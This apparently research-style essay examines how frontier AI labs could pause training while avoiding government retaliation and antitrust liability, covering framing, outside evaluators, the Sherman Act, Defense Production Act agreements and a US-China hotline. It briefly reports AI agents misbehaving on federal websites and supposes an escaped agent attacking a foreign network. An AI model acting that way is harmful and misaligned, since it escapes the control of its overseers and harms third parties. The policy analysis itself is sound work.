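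Most of this support would go to European companies whether or not an American lab paused. On September 2, ten days before Amodei's essay, France and the Netherlands said they wanted to "double down on targeted European action on frontier AI model development and access" (Government of the Netherlands (2026)). On December 3, the day of Elmore's answer in London, President Macron urged Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). If an American lab paused and then lost European contracts to Mistral, it would therefore be hard to show that the pause was the reason.

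European governments also disagree about how much, if anything, to spend on frontier AI. In September, von der Leyen said Europe could get the most value from AI without developing the leading models itself. A year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned in October that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). A long American pause would strengthen his argument, because catching up would look more feasible.

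The EU might give little protection to a European lab that refused to let its AI be used for military or national security purposes. The AI Act excludes systems used only for those purposes, so the lab would have to rely on its contract, as Constantin points out. If Mistral ever set limits like Anthropic's, its dispute would be with the French government, which would have few other European suppliers to turn to.

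An American lab has more to lose from the Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in the EU than from any money that goes to Mistral. But the Commission can use that power only against a model it considers noncompliant or too risky, and a lab's decision not to train its next model gives the Commission no new reason to do so.

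## Whether framing and coordination can prevent a backlash

Whoever is in office when a lab pauses, the lab can choose how to explain the pause, what it keeps doing for the government in the meantime, and whether to try to persuade its rivals to pause too. Explaining the pause well and continuing to serve the government would require little sacrifice. A joint pause would do more to prevent a backlash, because officials would have no domestic competitor to favor. But competition law makes a joint pause risky, and the labs would need help from the same officials whose reaction they feared.

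### Which reason to give

A lab can have several true reasons for a pause and has to decide which to put first. It could say that the model is dangerous, that thieves could steal its weights, or that it isn't yet reliable enough for the soldiers and analysts who would depend on it.

The plainest reason a lab can give for a pause is danger. When the heads of the labs cited danger in September 2026 to argue for a general slowdown, Trump called it a hoax. But OpenAI gave much the same reason for its own halt that month, and there are no reports that any official objected. This may be because OpenAI's agents had just misbehaved on federal websites, so officials didn't have to take the company's word that there was a danger.

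The risk of theft is the reason for a pause that best fits race framing. An official who wants to beat China can accept it without changing any beliefs, and the White House already worries about American capabilities leaking. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, though better protection of the weights wouldn't have prevented that. But the risk of theft only justifies waiting until the security work is done. An official could also reasonably ask the lab to start training in the meantime, since there is little worth stealing in the first weeks of a run.

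Reliability ought to appeal to the Pentagon, and the administration's AI Action Plan recommends research on making models more predictable for military use. But when Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, officials took this as a supplier telling them how to fight. Reliability is easier to use as a defense of a pause, because a pause doesn't restrict a product the military already has. Officers may still say they would rather test the finished model and judge for themselves.

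In November, Anthropic gave two reasons for its pause: the risk of theft and the danger from AI itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage, in which Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Citing the security of its weights gave people worried about China a reason to like the pause, and Anthropic could still be open about the danger. Saying the pause would last "at least" six weeks let customers plan, although it didn't commit Anthropic to an end date.

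Anthropic's statement that no incident prompted the delay is harder to judge. It avoided alarm and blame, but officials in 2026 seem to have acted mainly on failures they could see. Without a visible failure, they have to trust the lab's judgment.

Even readers who follow AI safety closely were unsure how to interpret the delay. One person commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one model and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. A third pointed to other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. A hostile official might also suspect that the pause was for show. But a delay that changed nothing would not set the country back, so nobody can consistently claim both that the pause was fake and that it helped China.

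Opinion polls only hint at which wording works with the public. Majorities in the September polls favored slowing down, even in the one that raised the prospect of China getting ahead, so mentioning China evidently doesn't eliminate support. But the pollsters asked different people different questions, so the polls can't isolate the effect of wording. Researchers could measure it by describing the same pause to randomly chosen groups and varying only the reason. That would still cover only voters, and the reaction that matters most to a pausing lab comes from a few dozen officials.

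The reason a lab gives for pausing also commits it to resuming once that problem is solved. If it cites theft and then stays paused after securing its weights, officials will conclude that it misled them. A lab that is worried about losing control of its AI should therefore say so, even if officials would be more receptive to concerns about theft.

### What the lab does while it is paused

Briefing officials privately before announcing a pause spares them a surprise and lets CAISI or the NSA examine the evidence. It doesn't guarantee goodwill, since officials had reportedly approved Fable's release days before Howard Lutnick restricted it. The administration blamed Anthropic's response to a later warning for the restriction, so answering officials' questions promptly may matter more than the first meeting. A briefing also gives officials time to apply pressure, as Pete Hegseth did in his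 private meeting with Amodei in February. A lab could limit that risk by deciding before the briefing and giving officials only a day's notice.

The evidence is strongest for continued service. The NSA kept using Mythos through a presidential ban because it needed the model. If an agency loses nothing it already has, its staff have little reason to ask for a new supplier and may even defend the current one.

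Clear conditions for restarting would help to show that a pause isn't an open-ended refusal. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 essay, quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic's own delay in November only partly did this. It delayed because its safeguards fell short of the standard it wanted, and it will restart if safety work has progressed enough by January, but it didn't define "enough" and will decide for itself. OpenAI restarted in October with tighter security and no internet access, conditions that may not have been sufficient but that an outsider could check.

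Amodei calls outside evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with some evaluators. Evaluators could answer the commenter's question about November by looking at the company's training schedule.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. Evaluators invited by a lab have no such power. If they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at the lab, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in the lab's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

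This is a serious problem if evaluators are supposed to stop a lab that wants to go too fast, but less so if they only have to confirm that a scheduled run didn't start, which is a simpler fact and harder to fake. But an official who distrusts the lab will probably distrust any evaluator it lets in. This administration would find confirmation from CAISI more convincing.

A lab can also support export controls on chips, which would protect the national lead while the lab pauses. Amodei wants the United States to talk to China about safety while "holding the line on export controls". If controls slowed Chinese labs by 10%, the American lead would grow by about a month every ten months, and making up for a six-week national delay would take 15 months, so the controls have to be in place long before the pause. Supporting controls also gives a lab little political protection. Anthropic was already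 arguing for tighter controls in 2025, and the Pentagon blacklisted it the next year.

### What changes if the labs stop together

If every leading American lab stopped, an administration that disliked the pause would have to pressure all of them, build up a weaker company, or start its own project. All of these are slower and harder than switching to the second-best supplier, as it could if only one lab paused.

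This protection depends on which labs join. If four labs paused and a fifth, five months behind, kept going, officials could back the fifth. The labs' existing group, the Frontier Model Forum, wouldn't be enough. Just Security points out that its members don't include Musk's AI company or any start-ups.

A joint pause makes retaliation against any one lab less likely, but it gives officials more reason to be angry because the country loses more of its lead. That is probably a good trade for a pause of a few weeks. If the pause lasted a year, an administration committed to the race might well use its emergency powers.

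### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering any justification. These usually include agreements to limit output, and a promise among rivals not to develop or release products looks very much like such an agreement.

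Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It would work like this:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it.
3. The other labs hear about the failure and stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and reduce the risk.
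5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves. If each decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little to sue over. If they sign a formal pact, a court could condemn it outright. If each lab instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a pact, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause work, but they also prove to a court that the labs had an agreement.

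A safety motive might not protect labs from antitrust law if they agree to pause together. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this justification "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be kinder to a monitored AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on bystanders, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

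The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a class of customers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

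The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the favorable response to it as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver, Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and confirmation from OpenAI's policy chief that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They argue that the companies must have known of the risk because they asked for permission, and that going ahead without it shows intent. They don't allege that the safety fears are fake, and they may not have to under the 1978 ruling.

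Their argument is weak on whether there was an agreement, because executives can publicly share an opinion without having made a deal, and OpenAI had its own obvious reason to stop training that month.

Suppose, hypothetically, that ten million subscribers paid $20 a month for a year, and a court found that the slowdown had made the product worth 5% less. The damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. Companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could pay that, so years of litigation and the chance of an injunction probably deter them more than the damages would.

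The lawsuit also puts a lab's political and legal interests in conflict. A lab that wants officials' support should explain publicly that it would like everyone to slow down, but to avoid being sued it should announce only its own conditions for pausing and not say what its rivals ought to do.

### Getting permission

The government has several ways to make a joint pause safer, and they differ in how much they ask of officials:

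| Route | What the government would have to do | Remaining legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department examines a specific plan and says it doesn't intend to challenge it | Suits by consumers and states, or a later change of mind |
| New guidelines | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explain how they would judge safety cooperation | Suits by consumers and states |
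| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | The president finds a threat to national defense, and officials approve and supervise an agreement | Conduct outside the agreement's terms |
| A new antitrust defense | Congress passes a law | The companies must prove good faith |
| A legal duty to stop | Congress sets thresholds that bind every lab | Very little, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

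A business review is the most modest request. Companies describe what they plan to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The procedure often takes months, according to Just Security, and no pause so far has lasted that long. But it can go faster. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, notes that the department issued several letters during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers cooperate. A letter lowers the risk of federal enforcement but doesn't rule it out, and it wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit, because consumers brought that case.

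General guidelines would help labs with smaller questions, such as whether their researchers may warn each other about a flaw. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

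Section 708, which governs voluntary agreements like those Trump opened to munitions makers in June, offers much stronger protection. It gives companies a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under similar state laws, for what they do under an approved agreement. The president must first find a threat to national defense, and the attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must then find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials must actively supervise the agreement, and a company that invokes the defense has to prove that it followed the terms. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, this section is permanent.

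The Pentagon official Michael Cadenazzi said the munitions agreements would let suppliers "essentially collude". Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, reports that he had been pushing for this for nine months. Cadenazzi wanted more missiles, and the pandemic letters were meant to speed up medical supplies, whereas a joint pause would use the same kind of permission to produce less. Section 708 doesn't clearly forbid that, but Trump would have to declare that the speed of American AI development might threaten the country's defense, which is nearly the opposite of what he said in September.

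Congress has a more direct proposal, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which a bipartisan pair from each chamber introduced on July 23, 2026. It would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to deal with listed risks, including theft by China, help with weapons, and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. The last is the one risk the June vetting order doesn't test for. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay and prove that they acted only to address the risk. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risk worse.

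Just Security presents these safeguards as strong, but its contributors helped develop the proposal. The requirement to act exclusively for safety may also be hard to meet, because a lab nearly always has some commercial interest in what its rivals do. Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to defense legislation (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

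The administration has responded coldly. Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination would protect them from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion. The same suspicion appears in Law360's headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. David Sacks has also refused to offer a waiver, so a joint pause currently has no obvious sponsor in the executive branch.

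Many antitrust specialists don't want an exemption either. Most of those quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, but several wanted guidance or quick business reviews. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room to work together under existing law than the debate suggests. That is probably true of joint testing and warnings about flaws. It's much less clear for an agreement to stop, which even the existing law on joint research doesn't protect.

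### What the hotline with China can do

If American labs paused together, Chinese labs would still keep working. The incident hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September could help a little. If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese network, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Chinese reports of the same failures in their own labs could also help a pausing lab, because officials would find it easier to believe that the danger was real.

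But a hotline limits nothing, and the one the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in June 1963 didn't remove any weapons. That August they signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could largely detect the other's violations from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

A training run is more like an underground nuclear test, which is hard to verify from a distance. To confirm that the other side had stopped, each government would need to know where the large clusters of advanced chips were, including any that used smuggled chips. It would also need to tell whether those clusters were training a new model or serving customers, which can happen in the same building. And each would want to keep the other's inspectors from stealing its labs' model weights. Placing evaluators inside the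 labs, as in Amodei's plan, would be very hard to arrange between the two countries, since each government would suspect the other's evaluators of spying.

Short pauses need less verification, because a cheater gains at most about as much time as the pause lasts. A country with a six-month lead could tolerate six weeks of Chinese cheating, but not a year. A first agreement could therefore be brief and serve mainly to test whether inspections work.

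Beijing would also have reason to doubt American motives. A proposal to slow down that comes with tighter chip controls could look like an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Even the finance minister of France, a US ally, suspected the American labs of something similar.

### Objections

Security language may intensify the race it is meant to calm. Amodei's November essay includes the line "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That reassures officials in the short run, but it also encourages them to judge every pause by its effect on the lead over China. By that standard, they would easily accept a six-week pause to protect model weights but probably not a year-long pause to work out why agents disobey, which may be the pause that matters most. Chinese officials can also read the essay and may see it as a reason to race. A lab could reduce the problem by talking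 about theft only when theft is the reason for a pause, and by saying from the start that loss of control would harm whichever country came first.

Joint limits may also protect the companies that write them. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals when he made them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and suggests another structure for safety talks. One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that keep out competitors.

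How fair this is depends on the limit. A freeze at current levels would keep the leaders in front, and licensing rules and expensive audits for everyone would also favor the large labs. A limit set above today's best models would let smaller companies such as Mistral catch up. Officials could therefore ask for that kind of limit and refuse the rest, which would also show whether the labs meant what they said.

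The last objection is that waiting for agreement may mean never pausing. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, signed by tens of thousands of people, asked all labs to stop for six months, but no lab did. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading labs verifiably did the same, but every lab could say that and continue while it waits for the others.

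The law won't pass quickly either. When companies were afraid to share information about cyberattacks, the agencies issued a reassuring statement in April 2014, and Congress passed a protective law 20 months later. If Congress took equally long from December 2026, the law would protect labs from August 2028. If Amodei's September warning about the next 6 to 12 months is even roughly right, a pause will come in time only if a lab can start it alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused alone in 2026, for a few weeks at a time, without a waiver or a promise from anyone else.
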